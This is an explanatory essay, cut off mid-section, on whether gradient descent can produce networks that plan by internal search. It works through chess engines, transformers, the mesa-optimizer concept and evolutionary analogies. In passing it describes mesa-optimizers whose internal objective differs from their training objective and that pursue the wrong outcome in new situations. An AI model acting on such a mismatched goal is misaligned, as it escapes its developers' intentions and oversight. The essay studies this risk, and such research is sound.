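# Modular and Entangled Planning in Neural Networks and the Irreducibility Argument

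## The three jobs in planning and how networks are trained

Planning is choosing what to do by working out where the options lead. A chess player plans when she rejects a capture because she foresees the recapture. Any planner has to predict what would follow from each option, judge which predicted results are better, and choose. The world model is whatever in the system does the predicting, the evaluator is whatever does the judging, and selection is whatever turns the judgements into a choice.

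Programmers have known how to write these jobs into software since about 1950. In a neural network, training, rather than a programmer, shapes the internal procedures through a very large number of small adjustments. According to the irreducibility argument, a world model, an evaluator and a selection step are each useless until all three exist, so training by small steps is very unlikely to produce a network that plans by search. The argument's strength depends partly on whether a network needs a separate part for each job.

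### A decision worked by hand

The standard scheme for planning in games comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He proposed scoring a chess position P with a function f(P) that adds the values of White's pieces and subtracts those of Black's, so a positive score favours White. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with smaller terms for things like mobility.

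Suppose that material is level, that White has two moves to compare, and that Black has two possible replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Pawn takes queen | 3 − 9 = −6 |
| Queen takes knight | Rook moves away | +3 |
| Bishop takes pawn | Knight takes pawn | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Bishop takes pawn | King steps aside | +1 |

Prediction supplies the four end positions, by applying the rules of chess to each pair of moves. Evaluation supplies the numbers in the last column. Selection then works backwards. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the queen's capture is worth −6 and the bishop's capture is worth 0. White takes the larger of the two and captures with the bishop. In Shannon's notation, White picks the move M_i that maximizes

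min over j of f(M_ij M_i P),

where M_i P is the position after White's move and M_ij is Black's reply to it. His own illustration has three moves with three replies each. The worst cases come to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

This lookahead has a depth of two, one move and one reply. At depth one, White would compare +3 with +1 and lose the queen. Shannon warned that a count of material means little in the middle of an exchange.

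The same blunder can also come from a fault in any one of the jobs. A world model that lacked the rule for pawn captures would miss the −6 line, so the queen's capture would appear to win a knight with no loss. An evaluator that counted only captured knights would score the queen's capture 1 and the bishop's capture 0, even if every prediction were correct. A selection rule that assumed the opponent would make the most convenient reply would compare +3 for the queen's capture with +1 for the bishop's. All three planners would play queen takes knight, so an observer who saw only that move could not tell which fault caused it. The observer would need to see the planner's moves in other positions or examine its workings.

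### Separate routines and learned mappings

A real game of chess has too many possible lines to list in a table. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand continuations after one move by each side and 10^120 over a 40-move game. Chess programs therefore look ahead a limited number of moves and apply the evaluator to the positions they reach. This is an example of explicit search, in which a system generates candidate plans, scores their predicted results and chooses among them while it runs. It is called tree search when the candidates branch, as the lines in the table do.

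Programmers usually put the jobs into separate routines, so each can be replaced. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, added a small neural network as a second evaluator alongside the one experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that either evaluator could be used with the same tree search, and that users could switch between them with a single setting. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network took about 63% of the points. The developers had trained the network on scores from earlier searches of moderate depth, so its evaluation of a position already reflected some looking ahead. They removed the handwritten evaluator in August 2023, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

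The routines can be learned and still remain separate. *Beyond Value* (2022) describes a game-playing agent with one learned component that predicts the situation 30 seconds ahead, another that ranks actions so that the search can discard most of them, and a third that estimates the probability of winning. An ordinary tree search combines them. Robotics researchers build similar systems, in which a world model predicts how a camera image would change under a sequence of actions and a score measures how close the result is to a picture of the goal. Because the search and the score are separate, an experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports such a test on a simulated pushing task. With the score unchanged, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes under a small search and in 67.4% under a larger one. The score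 also often failed to select a successful sequence that the search had already found.

The alternative is to go from situation to action without search. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) uses the standard term "policy" for a model that maps states to actions. Shannon considered a crude policy, a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every chess position, but dismissed it because chess has about 10^43 positions. A neural network replaces the dictionary with a learned formula that also gives answers for positions it wasn't trained on.

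How much of the planning such a formula has to absorb depends on what the programmers leave outside it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks in three formats, all on judgements from Stockfish:

- Given a board, the network outputs a move. Whatever predicting, judging and choosing takes place, takes place in the weights.
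- Given a board and a legal move, the network outputs an estimated chance of winning. A line of ordinary code tries every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so the final choice is outside the network.
- Given a board alone, the network outputs the chance of winning from there. Ordinary code applies the rules to produce each possible next position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Here the first step of prediction is outside the network too.

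The largest network of the second kind reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They note that the same network scored 2299 in a tournament among engines, and that nobody has tested such networks at the slow time controls of classical chess.

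Search still improves play considerably. Ruoss and colleagues also ran the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, in that tournament. Its rating was 2292 when it played its own preferred move, 2418 when it scored each next position, and 2858 with a tree search of 400 simulated continuations per move. These comparisons don't explain how the networks do so well without search. Reading the program's code can confirm that no search routine runs around the network, but it can't reveal what the learned weights compute.

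### Weights, activations and gradient steps

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input is a set of numbers, such as an encoding of the chessboard. The network's units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, very often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each move. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

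In a feedforward network, activations pass through the layers once, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, has 16 layers. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, applying the same weights again to earlier results. It can therefore perform more steps of calculation before an output and carry information from one moment to the next.

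Deep learning trains many-layered networks from data instead of handwritten instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training produces the features in every layer. It uses a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the output is far from the desired one. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system at that time had hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed very slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh examples until the loss stops falling.

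A single unit with two weights can illustrate a training step. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the inputs are 1 and 2, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The desired output is 2, and the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.125. The slope for each weight is the error (−0.5) times that weight's input, which gives −0.5 for the first and −1 for the second. A step of size 0.1 against the slope raises the first weight to 0.55 and the second to 0.6. The output is now 1.75 and the loss is about 0.031. The step changed both weights, and it changed the second twice as much because that weight had twice the influence on the output in this example.

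The same holds with billions of weights. At every step, gradient descent changes every weight with a nonzero slope, whatever job that weight may end up serving, so it doesn't finish one part of the network before starting on the next.

Each step also follows only local improvement. A common analogy, used for example in Boston University's course notes *NN I*, is a walker lost in foggy mountains who is looking for the valley. She can feel the slope under her feet but can't see any further. A much better setting of the weights may exist elsewhere, but it doesn't affect the next step unless the loss already slopes down towards it. Where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero and training hardly reduces the loss. A stretch of training like this is called a plateau.

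Researchers long expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, which are weight settings that no small change improves. LeCun and colleagues report that this is rarely a problem in large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality. Points where the gradient is zero but some small changes would still reduce the error are far more common.

Reinforcement learning covers the many cases where there is no correct answer to compare with, only a result such as a won or lost game. The policy tries actions, the environment returns a reward, and in one common method the gradient step makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. Reinforcement learning is also restricted to what is nearby, but in a different way. As Miłosz and colleagues note, the update assigns credit only to moves that the policy tries, so a move whose probability has fallen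 to zero cannot come back.

### Networks that search: the 2019 definition

Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's weights for one with a low loss. The network it finds might also perform searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper coined the term mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", for a trained network that meets this definition. The training algorithm is called the base optimizer.

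The definition concerns internal procedure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it does no searching; its designer did that. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. Of the three jobs, the definition requires an evaluator (the represented objective) and selection (the search for high scorers). The third, a world model, appears in Hubinger and colleagues' example of a network that runs a planning algorithm, which predicts the outcomes of possible plans and looks for a plan with a desired outcome.

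If training produces a mesa-optimizer, the network may carry out powerful optimization that its programmers never intended, and so take extreme actions. Its internal objective may also differ from the training objective, even if the network performs just as well on the training data. In new circumstances, it could then competently bring about the wrong outcome.

### Modular and entangled, and how to look inside

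A planning system is modular when each job has its own part, and one part can be replaced without changing the others, as a fork can be replaced without changing the spoon. Stockfish is modular in this sense because its evaluator can be exchanged. A network is entangled when the same weights or activations serve two or more of the jobs in planning. A spork is similarly entangled because the same piece of metal spears and scoops, so cutting the tines deeper to improve the spearing makes it hold less soup. "Separable" has several finer meanings, though, and a network can be separable in one of them but not in another.

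Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of methods for working out what networks compute. This sharing alone does not show whether a network uses the same machinery for prediction and evaluation. Researchers mostly use three tools to find out.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read particular information from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents the coming recapture, a researcher would record its activations on many positions, train the probe to predict the square of the recapture, and check it on positions held back from training. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, because the probe does not alter the network's own calculation.

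In ablation, the researcher interferes with the network by removing a piece and observing what breaks. The simplest way is to set the piece's activations to zero, but this can create disruptions that never arise when the network runs normally, so many researchers substitute the average value. Ablating a planner's evaluator should impair its judgements but leave its predictions intact if the planner is modular, and impair both if evaluation and prediction are entangled.

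Steering changes activations or weights along a chosen direction to test what that direction causes. In the method from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the experimenter runs the network on two contrasting inputs, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, scales the difference and adds it to the activations during a later run. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that directions among the weights can serve the same purpose. The same review warns that a direction that works on some inputs may have a weaker or even opposite effect on others.

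## The argument that planning cannot be built up piece by piece

Gradient descent changes a network slightly at each step, so it can reach a complicated mechanism only through a long series of simpler networks. The irreducibility argument denies that any such series is likely to lead to a planner. Writers rarely state the argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Planning by explicit search needs a world model, an evaluator and selection.
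2. Each of these is useless without the other two.
3. Gradient descent keeps only changes that lower the loss at once.
4. A network with none of the three therefore gains nothing by acquiring one of them, so training by small steps is unlikely to produce a planner.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 3 describes gradient descent fairly well, although each step uses only a sample of the training examples and can raise the loss on the others. The mathematics of parts that help only in combination also gives a more exact answer than "never". The argument depends mostly on premise 2.

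The premises come from people who disagree with each other. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a planning network that supports premise 1, but they ask when training would produce such a network rather than concluding that it won't. The closest thing to premises 2 and 3 is in an unfinished forum post about a slightly different mechanism.

### Loops, genes and weights

The post *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans with their own goals, who invented contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers rewarded. The post agrees that natural selection gave the brain an internal optimization process, a kind of reinforcement learning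 that runs over a lifetime, but argues that gradient descent is unlikely to do the same for a network.

The author's reason is that optimization needs loops. An optimizer produces a candidate, scores it, and repeats. A gene acts many times during a lifetime, and a neuron it helps build fires over and over, so one mutation can add a structure that repeats by itself. But in a feedforward network, each weight acts only once per pass. To assess ten ideas in sequence, the network would need the same assessing machinery in layer after layer, which the author calls "incredibly gerrymandered".

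This is also an objection to one of Hubinger and colleagues' reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers. According to the post, they argue that search algorithms are simple and compressible, and that networks tend to find simple algorithms. The author replies that search is short to write in a programming language only because the language has a command for loops, while a feedforward network has to implement each repetition separately.

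The author ends the post with the general principle that gradient descent lacks "a tendency to set up algorithmic structures with mutual dependencies", in which each component must already be in place before the others bring any serious benefit. This amounts to premises 2 and 3, applied to the repetitions of a loop. The author does not take the further step of applying them to a world model, an evaluator and selection.

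The author wrongly describes gradient descent as updating the weights one at a time, although it does calculate each weight's slope separately. The author exempts recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, from the claim. A commenter pointed out that current language models write out long chains of reasoning, which looks like a loop. The author replied that this differs from running an optimization algorithm inside a single pass. The claim therefore covers only what happens between a feedforward network's input and one output.

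### The optimizer that training found

The author soon gave up the argument, writing in the comments that a paper by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had falsified the claim that it was "forbiddingly difficult" for networks to implement internal optimization algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers let each position in a sequence use information from earlier positions. Transformers can often learn a new task from examples in the input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

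In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next observation in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so to predict well, a network had to work out the rule from the observations so far.

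They suspected that the trained network does this by fitting a small model Φ while it runs, taking gradient steps to reduce

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖²,

where s_t is the observation at time t and the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. The network then applies Φ to the latest observation to predict the next one.

An example with single numbers shows how an attention layer could do this. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4 and each number is double the last, so the next should be 8. Start with Φ = 0. The two pairs, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4, give a slope of −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. A step of size 0.1 raises Φ to 1, and the prediction becomes 1×4 = 4. A simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction. It multiplies the current observation, 4, by each earlier one, giving 4 and 8. It then multiplies each result by the number that came next, giving 8 and 32, and scales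 their sum, 40, by 0.1 to get 4. A second gradient step would raise Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single layer of this simplified "linear" attention learned the one-step procedure almost exactly. Deeper linear networks learned a procedure that also transforms the data between steps, which speeds up the fitting. The learned weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer).

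They then studied standard transformers, in which the first layer learned to join each observation to the one before it, creating the pairs that the fitting requires. Probes could read the next observation more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. As the sequence got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer network also fell in nearly the same way as that of seven steps of their theoretical algorithm, which they had tuned to predict well, not to imitate the network.

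Gradient descent learned both the pairing and the fitting, even though they depend on each other in the finished network, where the later layers need pairs to fit. The repeated fitting steps do not depend on each other in the way the forum post supposed, since one step already improves the prediction and a second improves it further. A commenter on the post reached the same conclusion, arguing that if a layer lowers the loss by computing one optimization step, training will reinforce that, whatever the other layers are doing.

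Another commenter noted that attention is close to a gradient step by design, so each layer has little to learn. This helps explain the result but also limits how far it generalizes, since optimization algorithms that are less like attention might still be hard to find.

The evidence has weaknesses too. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* criticizes an earlier paper by the same group, which had trained small transformers directly on regression problems. A gradient step for a linear model is a linear operation, so it is not very surprising that a linear attention layer can represent it. The post also compares how strongly the outputs of the network and of gradient descent respond to changes in the input. These sensitivities matched perfectly for one linear layer. For deeper linear networks they matched only after the researchers switched to a variant of gradient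 descent with an extra adjustable setting, and for standard attention they were close but did not match. Two systems can also make the same predictions by different methods.

The 2023 paper answers part of this by studying deeper and standard transformers trained only to predict what comes next. Its comparisons still rely largely on probes and on matching performance. In a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum summary of the earlier work, von Oswald limited the claim of a full mechanistic understanding to attention-only transformers on the simple problems his group had studied. The 2023 paper also calls for more work outside its controlled setting.

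The forum post's author withdrew the concession after reading the criticism. In a note at the top of the post, the author now describes the finding as a weird variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer, and maintains that looping optimization algorithms should generally be quite hard for gradient descent to discover. "Quite hard" is a weaker claim than "forbiddingly difficult". The results for seven-layer transformers are also evidence against the note's description of the finding.

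Neither position settles the case of planning. In a workshop abstract with the same title, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues define mesa-optimization as building an internal learning objective and then solving it by optimization. Their transformers fit that definition, but they don't choose actions or compare consequences. The fitted model makes predictions, and squared error measures how accurate they are, not how desirable an outcome is. The result shows that training can produce an optimizer in a small network, but leaves open whether it can produce a planner.

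### Three claims that sound like one

Part of the irreducibility argument's appeal comes from running together three different claims:

- **Roles:** planning involves predicting, evaluating and selecting.
- **Removal:** taking any part out of a finished planner breaks it.
- **History:** no part was useful before the others existed.

The roles claim follows from what planning means. It is about the jobs involved in planning and leaves open how many pieces of a network do them. The removal claim is about a finished system, and researchers can test it by ablation. It is plainly true of some planners. Without its evaluator, Stockfish could still list lines of play but would have no basis for choosing among them. The conclusion depends on the history claim, which is about earlier, simpler systems that no longer exist by the time anyone examines the finished one.

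The history claim doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a chess network first learns a crude heuristic, "capture valuable pieces". It loses many queens this way, so it next learns to detect whether a pawn guards the target square. This signal is a small piece of prediction, because it indicates that a recapture is coming, and it lowers the loss at once by correcting the heuristic. Later in training, other weights begin to use the same signal to compare longer exchanges, and the old heuristic fades because the comparison works better. If an experimenter now ablates the signal, the comparison fails. All three roles are present and the removal claim is true, but the history claim is false because the signal was already lowering the loss before the comparison developed.

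The example shows only that the inference is invalid. The history claim might still be true of a particular network, but showing that would require studying what the early versions of each part did. A perfect chess simulator connected to nothing would be useless in the sense that it would not improve a network's moves. But training doesn't usually produce a complete simulator first and find a use for it later. If a network is trained to predict its next input or to estimate its chance of winning, the training objective rewards prediction or evaluation directly, even if the network cannot yet perform the other roles.

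### Parts that become essential later

Biologists have had a similar dispute. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and effectively stops working when any one is removed. He used the example of a mousetrap, which needs its spring, hammer, catch, holding bar and platform to work. His biological examples included the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria use to swim. Behe argued that natural selection could not build such a system directly, by improving the same function in small steps, because a precursor with a part missing would not work. He accepted that an indirect route was possible in principle but thought it very unlikely for complicated systems.

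Behe's definition is a removal claim, but his conclusion about direct evolution needs a history claim. Almost eighty years earlier, the geneticist Hermann Muller had described how the first can be true while the second is false. In a 1918 paper on inheritance in fruit flies, he pointed out that each new mutation has to be useful in combination with whatever the organism already has, and that later mutations then adapt to its presence. A feature that was at first only useful can become necessary because other necessary features have changed to depend on it. Muller therefore expected evolution to produce interlocking systems with indispensable parts, which Behe later used as evidence against gradual evolution. The pawn signal in the chess network above has this kind of history.

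Richard Thornhill and David Ussery, in *A Classification of Possible Routes of Darwinian Evolution* (2000), sorted the possible paths into four kinds:

- In serial direct evolution, one component changes step by step while the rest of the system stays as it is. This can't produce an irreducibly complex system.
- In parallel direct evolution, several components change by small amounts at about the same time, so that each improvement makes the others more useful. This requires components that can work slightly better or worse.
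- In the elimination of redundancy, a system has more components than it needs and then loses some. The ones that remain become indispensable, like the stones of an arch after the builder takes away the scaffolding.
- In adoption from a different function, a component first spreads because it does another job.

The last three routes have plausible counterparts in training. A network's predictions and judgements might both improve a little at a time. Heuristics might keep its performance up while a rough search procedure develops, and then fade. A network might learn to predict because its loss rewards prediction, and later use the predictions to choose actions. Premise 2 has to exclude every route in the classification, but the argument as usually put considers only the first. The classification can't show which route, if any, real networks take.

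### Digital organisms with and without stepping stones

Evolution by small steps is easier to watch in a computer than in nature. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. The ancestral program could copy itself but not do logic. Programs that performed logical functions on numbers earned extra processing time and so reproduced faster.

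Programs earned rewards for nine functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. Programs had only one logical instruction to build it from, and even the shortest construction uses that instruction five times, along with other instructions to move the intermediate results around.

The researchers ran 50 populations in which all nine functions earned a reward, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved. These populations tried more distinct programs on average, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. No particular simpler function was necessary, however. EQU still evolved in some populations when the researchers withheld the reward for any one or any two of the simpler functions.

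They also traced the ancestry of one successful program. The first program in the line that could perform EQU had 60 instructions and differed from its parent by a single mutation. Deleting any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function. Nearly all of the 35 were in place before that mutation, and many had served simpler functions, though an observer who had only the finished program might have concluded that they had to appear together.

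Graham, Christensen and Oppacher, in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm for Reducible Complexity* (2007), produced a similar effect by changing the standard that organisms had to meet. Their organisms were arrangements of boxes on a game board, which copied and redirected a falling ball to score points. A penalty subtracted from the score rose over time, making the game harder. An organism counted as irreducible if it had at least five boxes and could not survive the loss of any one. Across 600 runs of 5,000 generations, the share of viable organisms that were irreducible rose from zero to about 90% by generation 1,000, then rose slowly towards 100%. Some organisms had more than a hundred parts, all of them critical.

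This is a simple form of Muller's process, since boxes that once only added extra points became necessary when the threshold rose. But a box might be critical here only because the organism needs the box's points to stay above the threshold. A world model and an evaluator depend on each other more closely, since the evaluator works on the world model's predictions. EQU is the better comparison because its instructions also pass results to one another.

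These experiments refute the general rule that a function which fails when parts are removed cannot have been built up piece by piece. The second set of Avida populations does support a conditional form of the irreducibility argument, because the complex function did not appear when nothing simpler earned a reward. For networks, the question is therefore whether the training task rewards partial planning. A chess network that predicts a single recapture already chooses better moves, so training gives some reward for partial planning. A task that a network can pass only with a complete ten-step plan, with no credit for anything less, would be much more like the environment in which only EQU earned a reward.

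The counts don't carry over to gradient descent. Avida mutates programs at random and keeps thousands of variants at once, including some that are no better than their parents or even worse. In the lineage the researchers traced, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU roughly halved the program's fitness, and EQU depended on that earlier mutation. Gradient descent has no such population in which a poor variant could survive, and its steps follow the slope of the loss.

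In other respects gradient descent has the advantage. It adjusts many weights together instead of relying on chance mutations, and a weight can take intermediate values, whereas an instruction is either present or absent. However, Avida programs can contain loops, which a feedforward network has to imitate by repeating machinery in several layers. The success rate of 23 in 50 in Avida therefore cannot be used to estimate how often networks learn to plan.

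### Planning as a gradual mixture

The routes so far treat a planner as a set of components, but another reply denies that networks build planners from distinct components. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from the winter 2022 cohort of SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars (a training programme for alignment researchers), objects to researchers' talk of looking for "the optimizer module". It predicts that planning in transformers and similar networks will be a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities, and will improve gradually as models become more powerful.

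The post's main analogy is a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. She has no time to search, so she relies on heuristics. Years of play have shaped them, and many come from earlier, slower searches. With more time, she might calculate a few moves ahead, ignoring most options and jumping past sequences she knows by heart. She never follows the tidy procedure of a chess program, and it would be hard to say exactly when heuristics end and search begins.

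Several of the reasons concern the limited space in a network. If each layer performed one step of a textbook tree search, the number of layers would cap the number of steps, and the search would probably do worse than good heuristics. Networks can also do several things at once by storing overlapping features in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Repeating one clean operation across layers would waste that capacity. A commenter replied that if superposition makes room for so much, a network could have room for the repetition too, especially for a general search process that lowers the loss on many tasks.

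The post also describes how an ordinary transformer could contain the beginnings of search without a separate search module. Attention can narrow a large set of options to a smaller one, and the layers between attention layers can process what is left. A running set of activations, which each layer reads and adds to, keeps track of the state. The network could then simulate an action in one layer and evaluate it in a later one, using different shortcuts at different depths. Each fragment could be useful before the others were complete, so premise 2 would fail because it requires all-or-nothing parts.

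The post's evidence for this picture is thin. Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Without its usual tree search, the program's network reached a rating of 3055, higher than that of the best human players. The post acknowledges that this doesn't establish internal search, since the network's heuristics might only approximate the results of simulating moves.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* and the forum author who defends the irreducibility argument both think, for similar reasons, that a feedforward network is unlikely to contain a clean, repeated search loop. They differ over what counts as planning. The grandmaster with one second left does no searching, so she does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts this but still concludes that current transformers perform some mesa-optimization, because it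 regards the binary question as unhelpful and is mainly concerned with long-term planning that could have catastrophic results. A defender of the irreducibility argument could accept nearly all of this and reply that explicit search remains out of reach. Whether a gradual mixture can grow into general search is therefore a separate question, and the answer in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* depends on architecture, since all its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

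The post also commits itself to predictions that could turn out false:

- Networks trained on small optimization problems will not rediscover the standard algorithms. The example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The prediction is that networks will use heuristics with some features of the recursive or dynamic-programming solutions, but not those solutions themselves.
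- The same will hold for networks trained to solve mazes or to play chess.
- A general-purpose language model such as GPT-3 will not call on an internal optimizer when it plays chess. Most of its decisions will come from highly refined heuristics learned from the training data.
- Such a model will use different internal circuits for chess and for Go, even though one clean search algorithm could in theory handle both. Researchers could test how far circuits depend on context by running a model on symmetrical problems and looking for the point where its processing diverges.

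The knapsack prediction drew the most specific disagreement. Dynamic programming solves the knapsack problem by building a table of the best value attainable at each weight limit. One commenter expected a network to learn this method if it had more layers than the largest weight in the problem, and perhaps an approximate version if it had fewer. The writer replied that finding the dynamic-programming algorithm inside a network would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

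## What it means for the parts of a planner to be separable

According to the irreducibility argument, no part of a planner was useful before the others existed. That is a claim about training, but most of the evidence comes from finished networks, where researchers ask whether the parts are separable. The word has at least four meanings:

- In description: an observer can name the roles in what the system does.
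- In location: different weights or activations carry out different roles.
- Under intervention: an experimenter can change one part while the others keep working.
- In history: one part was useful before the others existed.

The parts of a planner can be separable in description but not in location. Take a tiny chess network that decides whether its queen should capture a knight. The input g is 1 if a pawn guards the knight and 0 if not. One unit computes 3 − 9g, and the network captures if the result is positive. An observer can easily describe separate roles in which the network predicts that a guarding pawn will recapture, counts the loss of the queen as 9, and captures only if the exchange gains material. But the single weight −9 does both the predicting and the evaluating. If an experimenter changes it to −4.5, the network behaves exactly like one that assigns a probability of one half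 to recapture by a guarding pawn, and also exactly like one that assigns the queen a value of 4.5.

A lock and its key are separate objects, but recutting the key makes the lock useless, so they are separable in location but not under intervention. Two quantities can also be separable under intervention but not in location. Suppose a network stores a prediction p and an evaluation v as p + v in one neuron and p − v in another. Deleting either neuron damages both quantities, but an experimenter can still change one without changing the other, because half the sum of the neurons' values is p and half their difference is v. If p is 3 and v is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Changing them to 1 and −1 sets p to 0 and leaves v at 1.

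Parts that can be replaced separately now may also not have been useful separately when they first appeared. Anyone can replace a plug or a socket with another of the same standard, but the first plug was useless until there was a socket. Conversely, the pawn signal in the previous section's chess network was useful by itself early in training, and other parts later came to depend on it.

The irreducibility argument requires that the parts of a planner were inseparable as they developed. A finished planner with three neat modules could have developed either way, so finding modules would not confirm the argument. Entanglement counts against it only indirectly. If a single weight, such as −9, was used for both prediction and evaluation from the start, there was never a stage when the planner had prediction without evaluation. But two parts that are entangled now might have begun separately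 and merged later.

### The tangled counterpart

Some researchers hope to prove that capable agents must have separate parts. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. He defines both by how they connect to the rest of the system. A search process takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it, and almost nothing else passes in or out. This is broader than explicit search, because the process need not list and score candidate plans. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. This is separability under intervention, because putting in a new goal should produce a plan for that goal without any other change to the system.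 For Wentworth, a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts does not count.

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint argued that any neatly separated agent has a tangled counterpart that reaches the same plans. Suppose the separated agent fits its world model by gradient descent and then improves its plan by gradient descent. The counterpart starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

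1. Sample several possible world models.
2. Score each one by the standard the separated agent uses to fit its world model.
3. For each model, move the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, with larger moves for models that scored higher.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and its observations support rain over sunshine by 0.7 to 0.3. Carrying the umbrella is worth 1 in rain and −1 in sunshine. The separated agent first concludes that the chance of rain is 70%, then calculates that the umbrella is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The tangled agent samples rain and sunshine equally often. It pushes its plan 0.7 towards the umbrella each time it samples rain, and 0.3 away from it each time it samples sunshine. It also ends up carrying the umbrella, but never stores a chance of rain. Flint points out that a search of the computer's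 memory would not find a world model representing the agent's overall beliefs.

If the construction works, good plans alone don't prove that an agent has separate parts. But the construction still leaves a good deal of structure in place. Each sampled model still makes predictions, and the rule for what an umbrella is worth is still a separate line of code, so a programmer could change the goal without changing the rest. Flint suspects he could entangle the modelling and the planning further, but doesn't show how.

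The main reply is that Flint's tangled agent generally needs more computation. Flint accepts this, and says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. An agent with many goals could build one world model and use it for all of them, while the tangled agent would have to sample and score models afresh for every plan. Neither Flint nor Wentworth proves that efficiency forces a separation. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from 2024, still poses the question of under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

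Another of Flint's examples shows how efficiency could produce separate parts. A computer sends out simple robots, finds which ones collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them the next day. Nothing in this process is clearly a world model or a planner. To speed it up, the engineers train a predictor on video from the robots to estimate how well a new policy would do. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted results. The world model and the search are now obvious. They are also partly separable in history, since the scoring and choosing were useful before the predictor existed. But the engineers added the predictor deliberately and as a whole, which gradient descent can't do.

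### Looking for parts in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested for separability in location using nothing but the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, with the weight's absolute value as its strength. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 clusters, X_1 to X_12, and they scored the division by

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i),

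where W(X_i, rest) is the strength of the links from a cluster to the rest of the network, and vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of all the links at each of its neurons. A cluster with a fifth of this total going outside adds 0.2 to the score, so a low score means well-separated clusters.

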